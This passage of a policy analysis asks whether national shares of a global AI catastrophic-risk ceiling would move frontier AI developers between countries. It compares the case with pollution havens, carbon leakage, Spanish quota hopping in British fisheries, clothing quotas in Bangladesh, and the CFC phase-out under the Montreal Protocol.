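The wage is w, the permit price is τ, and the clean good's price is set at 1. World trade fixes both goods' prices, and the two equations then determine w and τ. Trade in goods therefore equalises permit prices among countries that make both goods with the same technology, whatever their quotas, so their firms gain nothing by trading permits across borders. It also makes a whole range of quota divisions efficient, whereas without it the only efficient division would give each country a quota proportional to its skilled labour.

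For AI, this would mean that American developers shrink, developers in countries with room under their risk shares grow, and Americans subscribe to foreign AI systems. Some of the model's assumptions suit AI well. AI output crosses borders almost freely, since anyone with an internet connection can use a system running in another country unless a government blocks it. The model also assumes that emissions do the same harm wherever they occur, and a global catastrophe would do roughly the same harm wherever it began.

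The result also depends on other assumptions that fail here. It requires each country to make both goods, and Copeland and Taylor acknowledge that very uneven quotas can push a country into making only one, after which permit prices diverge. Few countries have the computing, energy and talent for frontier AI, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, so India could not simply expand its very small industry. The main model also assumes that production can grow or shrink smoothly, but frontier projects come in large units. Copeland and Taylor show that the result can survive some kinds of economies of scale, but they note that trade in goods and trade in permits may reinforce each other in other models. Most countries would therefore still have good reason to trade shares. The argument fits China best, because China already has developers and, unless projects are very large, room for more. American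 customers could then switch to Chinese models without any American company moving.

Copeland and Taylor also show that trading permits can raise total emissions, but only by raising them in a country that has no limit. Suppose two regions have quotas and a third does not. One region sells permits to the other and makes less of the polluting good, so the good's world price rises. The third region, which exports the good, responds by making more. Its emissions rise unless its people use enough of their extra income to demand a cleaner environment. This could not happen if every state joined the AI agreement, but if some stayed out, permit trading between members might make frontier AI more profitable for developers outside the agreement.

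Trading unused shares or moving the project to India would raise total risk, because a project would go ahead that otherwise might not. The total would still stay under the ceiling if regulators had measured the risks correctly.

Permit trade can also reduce pollution. In *Trade and Transboundary Pollution* (1995), Copeland and Taylor found that free trade in goods can draw dirty industries to countries where permits are cheap, raising world pollution. Letting firms trade permits internationally creates a single price and removes that reason to relocate. The same logic supports letting AI developers buy risk share without relocating.

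### Free allowances against "AI leakage"

Governments can also try to keep companies at home by giving them free permits. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose this for AI in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. They coin the term "AI leakage" for companies relocating to avoid the cost of allowances, and take the remedy from carbon markets, including those of the European Union and California.

Bornstein and Bedi designed their scheme to make AI more efficient, cut emissions and help smaller companies compete, not to limit catastrophic risk. They would cap only the computing that companies use to run models for consumers, and leave frontier training unlimited, because they fear that a cap on development would harm research.

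In their model, a company chooses an amount of computing x. More computing reduces the model's errors, which they represent as x^(−k), but each unit costs a. If allowances trade at a price b per unit, the company's best choice is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Without the scheme, b is zero and x is larger. For example, if k is 1 and b is three times a, the scheme halves the company's computing. The number of free allowances isn't in the formula because a company can sell any it doesn't use, so receiving more makes it richer but doesn't change how much computing it does. Free allowances could therefore persuade a company to stay without weakening its incentive to limit its computing, as long as it would lose them by leaving.

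However, the model contains only one jurisdiction, so the company cannot relocate. Bornstein and Bedi "surmise" that companies would relocate, but they do not test this.

Free allowances would also do little for the American developer that wants to train in India. They remove the cost of a permit, but the US share can hold only two projects at 2%, whether the government auctions the places or gives them away. Bornstein and Bedi avoid this limit by giving companies more allowances as they do more computing, which a country with a fixed share of a global ceiling could not do.

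## Pollution havens: whether industry moves to weaker rules

Since the early 1990s, when the United States, Canada and Mexico negotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement, economists have tested whether limits on pollution drive companies abroad. Critics predicted that polluting factories would move to Mexico, where environmental rules were weaker, taking jobs from the other two countries and worsening Mexico's air. Research since then suggests that stricter rules do push some production abroad, but the effect is strong in only a few industries and very small in most.

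### The effect and the hypothesis

*Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor 2004) separates two claims that researchers have often confused. The first, the pollution haven effect, is that a country that tightens its environmental rules will export fewer polluting goods or import more of them, other things equal. The second, the pollution haven hypothesis, is that polluting industry will move from countries with strict rules to countries with weak ones when trade barriers fall.

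A strong effect is necessary but not sufficient for the hypothesis to hold. A country with weak rules may also have unreliable power or few skilled workers, which can cost a factory more than it saves on pollution control. A study can therefore find the effect and still reject the hypothesis.

Taylor breaks the hypothesis into a chain of steps:

1. A country's characteristics, above all its income, determine how strict its environmental rules are.
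2. Stricter rules make polluting goods more expensive to produce.
3. Differences in production costs determine where goods are made and where companies invest.
4. The resulting trade and investment change pollution, prices and incomes in each country.
5. The new incomes and prices change the rules, and the cycle repeats until it settles.

The causal chain behind pollution havens comes from a model that Copeland and Taylor published in 1994. In the model, a rich North and a poor South differ only in their workers' skills. Northerners earn more and want a cleaner environment, so their government taxes pollution more heavily. Once the two regions trade freely, the dirtiest industries move South and world pollution rises, because those industries now operate under weaker standards. The result is this clear because the model leaves out every other reason to trade.

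Each step can fail. On the first step, Taylor describes work by Fredriksson and Mani, who compared 118 countries and found that income had no direct influence on how strict a country's rules were once they accounted for political stability and honest government. Richer countries tend to have more of both, so income may still matter indirectly. On the third step, Elbers and Withagen showed in a model that skilled workers may leave a polluted region, which discourages industries that need them from gathering there.

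### Why early studies found little

For years most studies found no sign of pollution havens, and some economists called the idea a "popular myth". Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, give two main reasons why the studies found none, drawn from a review by Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor. The first is that trade also affects the rules. A government may relax its rules to protect an industry from foreign competition, or tighten them because a polluting industry has grown. A simple comparison of strictness and trade therefore can't separate the rules' effect on trade from trade's effect on the rules.

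The other reason is that strictness is hard to measure. Many researchers used companies' spending on pollution control, but few countries collect those figures and they are difficult to compare across borders. Others used emissions, which depend partly on where industry has already gone.

Spending figures can mislead even within one country. Suppose production becomes cheaper in Mexico, and the dirtiest American plants in some sector close as a result. The sector's imports rise, and its average spending on pollution control falls because the plants that spent most have closed. A researcher would see low control costs alongside high imports and might conclude that strict rules keep industry at home.

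Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, tried to remove this bias. They studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986, when spending on pollution control roughly doubled as a share of value added (the value of a sector's output minus its bought-in materials). At first, the data seemed to contradict the hypothesis, because the United States imported more dirty goods from Canada, a rich country with presumably tight rules, and if anything cleaner goods from Mexico. This was probably because Canada has abundant natural resources and Mexico had cheap labour.

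Over time, however, the sectors whose pollution control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from both Mexico and Canada. To correct for the remaining bias, Levinson and Taylor predicted each sector's costs from conditions in the states where it operated, such as local incomes and the pollution from other industries. They estimated that spending an extra percentage point of value added on pollution control raised a sector's net imports from Mexico by 0.14% of its American sales, and from Canada by 0.79%.

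For the average sector, higher control costs explained about a tenth of the growth in trade with the two countries. For the 20 sectors whose costs rose most, by 2.7 percentage points on average, the share estimated by the same method is more than half, although Levinson and Taylor warn that an estimate based on average sectors may not hold for extreme ones. The method also failed one of the standard checks on its assumptions, so the exact sizes are doubtful. Simpler estimates that skip the prediction step still show an effect, but a smaller one.

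These results support the effect but are little evidence for the hypothesis, since Canada was not a pollution haven. The costs of pollution control were also small, at 1.22% of value added in the average sector and 11.8% in the most burdened one, the smelting of metals such as copper and aluminium.

### Studies across many countries

Chiappini and Gerard measured environmental strictness with a new index that combines the number of climate laws a country has adopted, the number of relevant treaties it has signed or ratified, and a measure of enforcement. They compared the index with foreign direct investment, meaning the stakes that companies hold in businesses abroad, from 111 source countries in 121 host countries between 2001 and 2018. A rise of one standard deviation in a host's index was associated with 22.3% less investment from abroad.

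Adopted policy, specifically national laws rather than treaties, accounted for this result. Measured enforcement had no significant effect. Chiappini and Gerard suggest that investors treat a new law as a credible sign of future costs, while enforcement is harder to judge from outside. Their enforcement measure may also be too crude to show an effect, because it only compares a country's emissions per dollar of output with the level its mix of industries would predict, and includes no data on inspections or fines.

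The 22.3% figure calls for caution because it covers investment in all sectors, including banks and insurers. Their pollution-control costs must be tiny, so the index probably picks up other changes in countries that pass many climate laws. Chiappini and Gerard say they may not have fully isolated cause and effect and that their results could reflect only correlation. They also found no significant effect among the two-fifths of host countries with the lowest scores, so a country with few rules may gain little by dropping more of them.

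The effect is smaller in trade data. Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, examined exports among 31 countries, including China, India and Indonesia, from 1990 to 2006. Differences in the strictness of environmental rules had no measurable effect on manufacturing exports as a whole. In the five most polluting sectors, exports fell by 1.1% when the exporting country's rules became 10% stricter relative to the importing country's. Karlsson also tested nine polluting sectors separately and found a robust effect in only three: iron and steel, industrial chemicals and other chemicals.

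The 1.1% estimate depends on how the model treats globalisation. When Karlsson added data on countries' domestic sales but did not account for the general growth of international trade, the effect was no longer statistically significant. An earlier OECD study, *Do environmental policies affect global value chains?* (Kozluk and Timiliotis, 2016), used the same index of strictness and found an effect about half as large. It reached a similar conclusion, that environmental policy is not a major driver of trade but has some influence on what countries specialise in.

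Saleem and Gozgor (2025), in *Pollution havens or competitive advantage?*, rejected the pollution haven hypothesis for South Asia's exports to OECD countries, even though the region has weaker environmental rules than its rich customers and some of its polluting exports have grown. Writing for ProMarket in 2026, they attributed that growth at least as much to other causes, such as changes in demand and supply chains, as to weak rules. Their finding does not contradict Karlsson's, because strict rules can reduce an exporter's sales even if weak rules are not the main reason for another country's success.

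The European Union's emissions trading system more closely resembles a ceiling divided into shares. Since 2005 it has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, while most of their foreign competitors have paid nothing. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence that this had shifted trade. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, compared companies' emissions inside and outside Europe from 2007 to 2014 and found no sign that the system had moved emissions abroad.

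Both studies cover years when permits were mostly cheap and governments gave industry many of them for free. They are good evidence that a low carbon price causes little leakage, but they cannot show how much a high price would cause. Leakage can also happen without any factory moving. Saleem and Gozgor point out that a steelmaker facing higher costs may cut output or delay investment at home, while its customers import more.

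### Costs and mobility

The findings are consistent if relocation depends on both how much a rule costs an industry and how easily the industry can move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that pollution control is a small part of total costs in most American industries and has no relation to their trade. The industries with the highest control costs also tend to be the least mobile. A cement works may spend heavily on filters, but it has expensive equipment and needs to be near its customers. A clothing factory could move more easily but has little pollution to control. Averages across all industries therefore show almost no effect. Ederington and colleagues did find a significant effect when they looked separately at polluting industries that were also "footloose", meaning easy to move.

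Economists do not fully agree on which industries are footloose. Karlsson notes that earlier researchers classed all three affected sectors, including iron and steel, as footloose because these sectors depend less on local resources. Saleem and Gozgor, however, describe steel as tied to its location by infrastructure and local demand. They count technology companies as footloose, but that label only partly fits a frontier AI developer, because its model weights are far easier to move than its computing hardware.

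*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) offers battery recycling as a counterexample to the World Bank's *World Development Report*, which in 2020 still maintained that strict environmental rules had not caused large relocations. Recyclers break up old car batteries and melt down the lead, some of which escapes into the air. Controlling this pollution is expensive, and the batteries are easy to transport. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for airborne lead from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5.

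Lead in the air near the affected American plants, most of which recycled batteries, fell by 44%. After several flat years, American exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 62% from 2003 to 2008 and by 243% over the next five years. In comparable Mexican metal industries, it grew by 78% in the first period and fell slightly in the second.

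Tanaka and colleagues had no measurements of airborne lead near the Mexican plants, so they compared births to mothers living within two miles of a recycling plant with births to mothers living two to four miles away, before and after the American rule changed. The proportion of babies born weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5%. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer women, it rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8%. They found no significant change among mothers in private hospitals or other public ones.

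The evidence is strong because the American rule changed sharply while the Mexican one stayed the same, and trade, production and health all shifted in the expected direction. But the case may be unusual. Tanaka and colleagues say that industries with such high pollution-control costs seldom have inputs and outputs that are so easy to transport. The batteries could also be exported to only one poor country, because the United States never ratified the Basel Convention, which restricts trade in hazardous waste, and had agreements to export such waste only to Canada and Mexico.

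Even so, most of the industry stayed. American output of lead from recycled batteries fell by 13% between 2007 and 2014, and 10 of the 15 plants remained open. Plants could keep operating if they installed better filters and enclosed their dusty work areas. By one estimate, meeting the new standard would cost 14 plants a total of $9.6 million a year, or roughly $9 per tonne of recycled lead, well under 1% of its price. Either that estimate was too low, especially for older plants, or a very small difference in cost can make a mobile industry relocate.

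As reports and press coverage raised awareness of the danger, Mexico's government proposed limits on emissions from recycling plants, which took effect in January 2015. The response took six years, and babies born near the plants were harmed in the meantime. This is roughly the feedback in the last step of Taylor's chain, although public concern seems to have driven it more than rising incomes did.

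### The efficiency argument in the Summers memo

Some economists would ask whether moving pollution to poorer countries is bad at all. The best-known case for it is an internal World Bank memo from December 1991, signed by Lawrence Summers, then the Bank's chief economist. It argued that the Bank should encourage more dirty industry to move to poor countries. The memo leaked and caused an outcry, and Summers later said that the passage was meant ironically. Its reasoning still deserves an answer, because a similar argument could favour moving frontier AI to India or Nigeria. It has three stated premises:

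1. The cost of pollution that damages health depends on the earnings people lose through illness and early death. This cost is lowest where wages are lowest.
2. Harm rises faster than pollution does. The first units do little damage in a clean place, while the same units added to a dirty city do a lot.
3. People care more about a clean environment as they become richer. Someone who expects to die young of other causes has less reason to worry about a slight risk of cancer in old age.

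The argument also needs two premises that the memo leaves largely unstated. The harm must stay near its source, so that moving a factory moves the damage too. The people exposed to the pollution must also gain enough from the move to make up for the harm. If all five premises hold, the rich country can pay the poor one to take the factory and both end up better off.

Copeland and Taylor's 1994 model formalizes this result. It assumes that pollution stays local, everyone within a country is identical, and each government sets its pollution tax at the efficient level. Trade then makes both countries better off, even though dirty industry moves to the poorer one. Taylor stresses that the pollution haven hypothesis only predicts where industry goes and does not imply that anyone loses.

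The premises are disputable even for ordinary pollution. The first treats a life as worth less because an employer pays less for the person's work. The third measures how much people mind pollution by what they would pay to avoid it, but poor people have less to spend on anything. The Mexican recycling plants also cast doubt on the assumption of compensation. The damage fell on the babies of poorer mothers, while the direct gains from trade went to the recyclers and their customers. The mothers would have gained only if wages, taxes or some other payment had reached them.

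For a global catastrophe the argument fails earlier, because the harm does not stay near the source. Suppose a factory does damage worth d_A each year in country A and would do d_B in country B. Moving it from A to B changes the total damage by

d_B − d_A

which is negative whenever B suffers less. Now suppose instead that an AI project has a yearly probability r_A of causing a global catastrophe if it operates in A, and r_B if it operates in B. The catastrophe would do damage D, added up over the whole world. Moving the project changes the expected damage by

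(r_B − r_A) × D

D is the same wherever the project operates. If the two probabilities are also the same, the move reduces nothing.

The memo's three premises then do not apply. Locating development in India, where wages are low, would not make a catastrophe less costly in lost earnings, because the catastrophe would kill Americans and Nigerians as well as Indians. No country is a cleaner place to put the risk, since everyone already faces the same total. Even if Indians were willing to accept more risk in return for money, they could not consent for the people in other countries who would also bear it. Equal per-capita shares also conflict with the first premise, because they give each person the same claim regardless of earnings.

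Moving a project could still be efficient for ordinary reasons, such as cheaper power or land. Parts of the memo's argument still apply to the local harms of a data centre, such as noise or the use of scarce water. But a move reduces catastrophic risk only if the project is safer in the new country, so that r_B is lower than r_A. If supervision there is weaker, r_B is probably higher and the move makes everyone worse off, including people in the country that gave the project up.

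Companies may move even when the world gains nothing from it. Taylor notes that the model predicts the same movement of dirty industry even when pollution crosses borders, because companies respond to their own costs rather than to where the damage falls. A developer would likewise consider how much more risk each country's share allowed, whether or not moving made anyone safer.

### A ban instead of a cost

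Pollution rules mostly make production somewhat more expensive, while a full national share forbids a new project. Suppose a frontier project produces $20 billion of value added a year, earns a profit of $6 billion, and would cost an extra $4 billion a year to run abroad. If a safety rule cost the developer the same fraction of value added as pollution control cost the average sector in Levinson and Taylor's data, it would pay $244 million a year. At the rate for the most burdened sector, it would pay about $2.4 billion. In both cases, staying would be cheaper than moving, even if the other country had no such rule.

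If the home country's share is used up, and the developer can neither buy more nor make the project safe enough to fit, it loses the whole $6 billion by staying, so it would move. The small effects found in most pollution studies therefore don't show that developers would stay. Those effects also can't be scaled up to predict how many would leave, because the studies include almost no cases in which a rule made production at home impossible. Quotas that blocked further production at home are a closer match, and the next section covers several.

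Trade in shares would make AI more like the pollution cases, because developers would face a price instead of a ban. The $2 billion a year that a 2% project paid for its share in the earlier example would be 10% of the value added assumed here, close to the highest burden in Levinson and Taylor's data. At that price, whether developers left would depend heavily on how easily they could move, as it did for battery recyclers. The European experience suggests that few would leave if the price were low and they received free allowances.

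### Spare allowance instead of weak rules

A pollution haven attracts factories by letting each one pollute more. Under equal per-capita risk shares, India could hold every AI project to the same safety standard as the United States does and still attract developers, because it would have spare risk allowance.

Equal per-capita risk shares change several links in Taylor's chain. Population, not income, sets each country's limit, so a country cannot attract developers by choosing a looser one. The last step also weakens, because India's share of the ceiling would not shrink even if Indians demanded stricter rules as they grew richer. Each project a country hosts leaves less of its share for the next, whereas Mexico's lead limit applied to the air around each plant and did not cap the number of plants. In the 1994 model, world pollution rises when industry moves South, but a global ceiling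 would stop total risk from rising past the limit.

This assumes that host countries measure risk honestly. A government that wants another project could approve a risk estimate that is too low, so that the project appears to fit within the country's share. Economists call the equivalent in pollution policy "environmental dumping", or setting weaker rules than a government would choose if it were not competing with others. The temptation to understate risk would be greatest for countries whose shares are full or were always too small. India has less need to do so while much of its share is unused.

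A host might also underestimate risk without meaning to. In a model by Wu that Taylor describes, the home government knows how dirty each company is, while the foreign government knows only the general pattern. This gap reduces the amount of dirty production that ends up abroad, because the foreign government has to give up some of its gains to get companies to reveal how dirty they are. Indian regulators would probably be at a similar disadvantage with an arriving American developer, since American regulators would have had years to study it. But Wu's result requires a government that recognizes its lack of information and bargains accordingly. A regulator that simply accepted the developer's own estimate would have no such protection, and its spare allowance would work much like a weak rule.

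## National quotas that moved an industry: fishing, textiles and ozone-depleting chemicals

In at least three industries, national limits have moved business to countries where the limits left more room. Spanish owners registered fishing boats in Britain to use its quota. Asian clothing companies turned to countries that had not filled their export limits. Production of ozone-depleting chemicals shifted toward China and India, which had later deadlines for ending it. No treaty divided these limits by population, but the limits left some countries with room that others lacked, as equal per-capita risk shares would.

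### Spanish boats on the British register

In 1983 the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, began dividing the allowed catch of many fish stocks among its members, mainly according to what each had caught in the past. A catch counted against the quota of the country whose flag the boat flew, wherever the owners lived. Spain joined only in 1986, and its boats had limited access to other members' waters for another ten years.

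Spain had more fishing boats than its grounds could support. Robinson, Pascoe and Hatcher (1998) report in *Why are the Spanish fishing our waters* that almost 460 Spanish vessels worked Gran Sol, a ground off Ireland, before European states extended their fishing limits in the late 1970s. Spaniards still wanted hake, so some owners set up British companies, moved their boats to the British register and fished there. This became known as quota hopping.

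The first boats arrived in 1979, before the quotas existed, so the earliest owners must have come for access to the waters. The fleet grew after 1983, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Non UK Beneficially Owned Fishing Vessels*, a short official history. There were 54 Spanish-owned boats in November 1985 and 73 a year later, according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament. Of the 19 extra boats, 17 were British boats bought by Spanish owners. The government estimated that there were about 140 foreign-owned boats by April 1989, most of them Spanish (Hansard, 1989).

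In 1996, when their number peaked at 160, these boats landed 8% of the British catch of the main quota species combined, but 49% of the hake and 53% of the plaice, according to Hansard. Dutch-owned boats probably caught most of the plaice.

A boat could change flags without changing much else. The *Shark*, built in a Spanish yard in 1963, flew the Spanish flag until it joined the British register in 1986. In 2008 it still sailed from La Coruña in northern Spain. Its owner was a London company run by two brothers in La Coruña, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Reports on the investigations of the fire on board the fishing vessel* (2008).

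### The "real economic link"

Britain tried to keep its quota for its own fishing industry by attaching conditions to fishing licences. From January 1986, licences required boats to operate from British ports. Officials accepted that a boat did so if it landed and sold half its catch in Britain, or visited a British port at least four times every six months. Other conditions covered social security payments and the nationality of the crew. The European Court of Justice's *Report for the Hearing delivered in Case C-216/87* (1989) records that the fisheries minister sent 29 letters revoking licences in May 1987.

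The Merchant Shipping Act 1988 went further by requiring British citizens living in Britain to own at least 75% of a boat or of the company behind it, and to hold at least 75% of the seats on the company's board. The boat's managers also had to direct it from Britain. When the Act took full effect in April 1989, Factortame Ltd and other companies, mostly with Spanish shareholders, lost the registration of 95 boats. Many stayed in port for up to 18 months while the owners fought the Act in court.

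The European Court of Justice ruled on the licence conditions first. In *Regina v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte Jaderow Ltd* (1989), it held that a state could require boats using its quota to have a "real economic link" with that state. The link had to concern a boat's fishing operations and the communities that depended on fishing. Landings and regular port visits could serve as evidence of the link, within limits.

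The European Court of Justice, in *The Queen v Secretary of State for Transport, ex parte Factortame Ltd* (1991), struck down the ownership rules' nationality and residence requirements because they discriminated against citizens of other member states. It ruled that national fishing quotas could not justify them. Britain could still require managers to direct a boat from Britain, but could not refuse the boat because those managers took instructions from a head office in another member state.

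Owners have an incentive to do only the minimum that a link test requires. After the Jaderow judgment, ministers planned to tighten the rule on port visits (Hansard, 1990). A boat that landed less than half its catch in Britain would have to visit a British port four times every half-year, at least ten days apart, and stay at least eight hours each time. It could have met that test by spending 64 hours a year in British ports.

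Since 1999, vessel owners have been able to choose how to show an economic link to Britain. *Economic Link* (2020), a consultation paper from Defra, the British environment ministry, lists the options at that time: land half the catch in Britain, recruit half the crew there, spend half the operating costs there, or show a link in another way, usually by donating quota for small boats to use. From 2016 to 2019, about 30 English vessels a year missed the landing target, and 77% of them donated quota. The donations were worth over £10 million, but on average small boats could have used only about half of the fish.

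England now has stricter rules. Under Marine Management Organisation's *Economic link guidance* (2024), a vessel must land at least 70% of its quota catch in the UK, have UK residents work at least 70% of its crew days, or transfer quota. It can also combine these. A vessel that lands everything abroad and has no UK crew must give up quota worth

0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the value of its landings

so in England an owner can pay for a link without having one. Scotland has no crew option. Scottish Government's *Fishing*, its guidance on the rules for 2026, asks boats to land 70% of their mackerel, 70% of their herring and 55% of their other main species in Scotland, or give up quota.

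Britain has gained some landings and some donated quota, but foreign companies still own much of the industry. The BBC found that vessels owned by companies based in Iceland, Spain and the Netherlands held 55% of England's quota by value in 2019. Defra estimated that English vessels landed £80 million of quota fish abroad each year, compared with £89 million at home.

Whether Britain lost by this depends partly on what the newcomers paid. Robinson and colleagues argue that selling fishing rights to a foreign owner can benefit both sides, since nobody has to sell. But many Spanish boats arrived while licences were freely available, so British fishermen received little for those licences. A country with an unused risk share could make the same mistake if it admitted the first AI developers without charging them.

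### Safety and catch inspections

In January 2008 the *Shark*, a Spanish-owned boat on the British register, caught fire off Ireland. Someone had deliberately disabled its smoke alarm, the emergency fire pump did not work, and none of the crew had taken the required safety courses. The skipper waited six hours before calling the rescue services. Four days later the *Royalist*, also Spanish-owned and on the British register, flooded and sank. Everyone survived both accidents.

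Responsibility for the *Shark* was split between Britain and Spain. A company in Scotland managed it on paper, as British law required, but considered safe operation the owners' job. The owners relied on an unpaid retired skipper, who did not check the emergency equipment or whether the crew held drills. Since 2001 Spanish officials had been able to inspect such boats on Britain's behalf, but they did not check the crew's certificates. British officials were supposed to send the Spanish officials a report every three months on boats suspected of lacking valid papers. They never sent these reports, though they sometimes raised individual cases.

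Two accidents are not enough to show that foreign-owned boats were more dangerous than others. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch also recommended a safety review of all large British fishing vessels, whoever owned them. But the *Shark* shows that a boat can meet a rule about local management while nobody in the host country controls its safety.

Britain also struggled to check what boats caught. The authorities could track larger boats' positions by satellite, but the National Audit Office (2003) judged the chance of a physical inspection, at sea or on landing, to be low. In 2010 a navy crew had to board and search a Spanish boat off the Isles of Scilly to discover that its logbook omitted more than 500 kilograms of fish. Investigators then linked the boat to one on the British register and uncovered illegal transfers of fish between vessels. A court fined the companies and skippers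 £1.62 million, according to the government news story *HMS Tyne nets record-breaking catch*.

### Clothing quotas and the rise of Bangladesh

The Multi-Fibre Arrangement, in force from 1974 to 1994, allowed rich countries to limit clothing and textile imports from each developing country separately. A successor agreement phased the limits out by January 2005. A garment counted against the quota of the country that made it, so a South Korean company that had used up its quota could sell more shirts only by making them elsewhere.

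Daewoo, a South Korean conglomerate, turned to Bangladesh, which exported almost no clothing and had unused quota. Yung Whee Rhee's *The Catalyst Model of Development* (1990) describes Daewoo's partnership with Desh, a new Bangladeshi company. Daewoo trained about 130 Desh employees in South Korea in 1979, helped set up the factory and sold its shirts abroad in return for royalties and commission. Desh produced 43,000 shirts in 1980 and 2.3 million in 1987, although it had ended the agreement with Daewoo in 1981. During those years, 115 of the trainees left, many to start or join other clothing companies.

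The industry soon grew beyond Desh. Clothing exports rose from about $32 million in the financial year 1983–84 to $116 million a year later, according to the Bangladeshi garment manufacturers' association. The United States responded in 1985 by imposing quotas on Bangladesh too. Equal per-capita risk shares would rule out such a response.

Bangladesh's clothing exports rose from $6.4 billion in 2004–05, the last financial year with quotas, to $21.5 billion in 2012–13, although many observers had expected buyers to switch to China once the limits ended. Low wages, experienced workers and duty-free access to Europe helped, as did temporary limits that the United States and the EU put on Chinese clothing. The Maldives had also attracted foreign clothing factories with its spare quota, but nearly all of them closed around the time the quotas ended. Spare quota brought factories to both countries,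 but only Bangladesh had enough other advantages to keep them.

Bangladesh's factories later became known for deadly accidents. A fire at the Tazreen factory in November 2012 killed at least 112 people, and the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in April 2013 killed more than 1,100. The quotas helped to create the industry, but they did not cause the accidents. Rana Plaza collapsed eight years after the quotas ended, and exports had more than tripled by then. The building's owner had added floors without a permit, and managers sent people back to work after cracks appeared. No one can know how many workers would have died if the same clothes had been made elsewhere.

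The state had too few inspectors for an industry of that size. After Rana Plaza, foreign clothing brands and trade unions signed a binding agreement that brought independent engineers into about 1,600 factories. The brands had that influence because they could stop buying from a factory that refused repairs.

### Later deadlines for ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and insulating foam. It set each country's limits as percentages of its own past production and consumption. Developing countries got later deadlines if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year, and China and India were well below that threshold. Industrialised countries had to stop making CFCs for most uses by 1996, while developing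 countries did not have to freeze production until 1999 and had until 2010 to end it.

China and India became the largest remaining producers, but very little of the industry moved there. When the freeze began, their limits were about 47,000 and 23,000 tonnes a year, together around 7% of the roughly one million tonnes the world produced in 1986. Most Western manufacturers switched to substitutes instead of relocating their CFC plants, while Chinese and Indian companies supplied demand at home and in other developing countries. In 1999, the treaty's fund for developing countries agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their plants, and both stopped nearly all production before the 2010 deadline.

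The treaty also allowed a form of quota trading, in which one country could transfer part of its production allowance to another if the two stayed within their combined limit and notified the treaty's secretariat. Manufacturers could then close one plant and concentrate production in another. China's and India's larger role came mainly from the later deadlines, not from these transfers.

A trade ban kept producers from moving outside the treaty. Non-members could still make CFCs, but members stopped importing CFCs from them in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. By 2009 every UN member state had joined, although financial help also gave poorer countries a reason to join.

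The most serious known breach came after the phase-out. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or about 25%, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make foam.

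In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues located much of the source. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. The researchers traced the air's path with weather models and estimated that emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. China stepped up inspections, and later measurements showed emissions had fallen back by 2019.

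Atmospheric measurements thus gave outsiders evidence that did not depend on China's own reports, but about five years passed before anyone published the discovery. Researchers could trace the gas to eastern China because the stations were downwind of it, but much of the world had no such coverage. The origin of the rest of the increase remained uncertain.

### How AI compares

| | Fishing | Clothing | CFCs |
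|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 90 more foreign-owned boats in four years | First factory running within about two years, large exports within five | Shift over roughly a decade |
| What moved | Registration, often without a change of home port | Skills, orders and factories | Mostly production shares, with few companies moving |
| What the host gained | Some landings and donated quota | A lasting industry in Bangladesh, but not in the Maldives | A temporary industry that the treaty then closed |
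| How outsiders could find breaches | Boarding boats and comparing records | Checking goods at the border and visiting factories | Measuring the air |

AI projects could move as fast as fishing boats if the host country already had suitable data centres to rent, but the move would take years if it had to build them first. Under a rule that counted risk by nationality, a developer could copy the boat owners more closely by registering a company in the host country or buying one there. Judging by Factortame, even a requirement for local managers may achieve little if those managers take orders from abroad.

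The host might not gain what Bangladesh did. Desh's trainees could start rival companies because sewing machines are cheap and they could take much of what they had learned with them. Indian engineers who learned to run a frontier training programme would still need billions of dollars' worth of chips to compete with their former employer. If the staff stayed in California and worked remotely, few Indians would learn the work. Some data centres might remain after the share system ended, but the developers could leave, as the clothing factories left the Maldives.

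A trade ban could work for AI. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the agreement or to buy AI services from them. Few suppliers make the chips, so a ban on selling them would be easier to enforce. But chips already in a country would keep working, and people could smuggle in more.

AI differs most from CFCs in detection, because no atmospheric measurement can reveal a badly run training programme. Satellites can reveal a large data centre, as they did in Inner Mongolia, and its power supply gives some idea of its computing capacity. But a careful training programme and a reckless one could use the same building and amount of electricity. Inspectors would need access to the developer's records, systems and staff, much as the British authorities had to search the boats. They would also need to find the problem before a catastrophe, whereas the world had several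 years to trace the CFC-11.

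## What would draw developers to India, Indonesia or Nigeria, and what would hold them back

A country with an unused risk share can allow a developer to work there. The developer also needs a huge supply of electricity, tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips and a home government that will let it move abroad. These requirements matter more than ordinary cost differences between countries, because money cannot meet them quickly and the cost differences are small compared with the value of a frontier project.

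### What a location is worth

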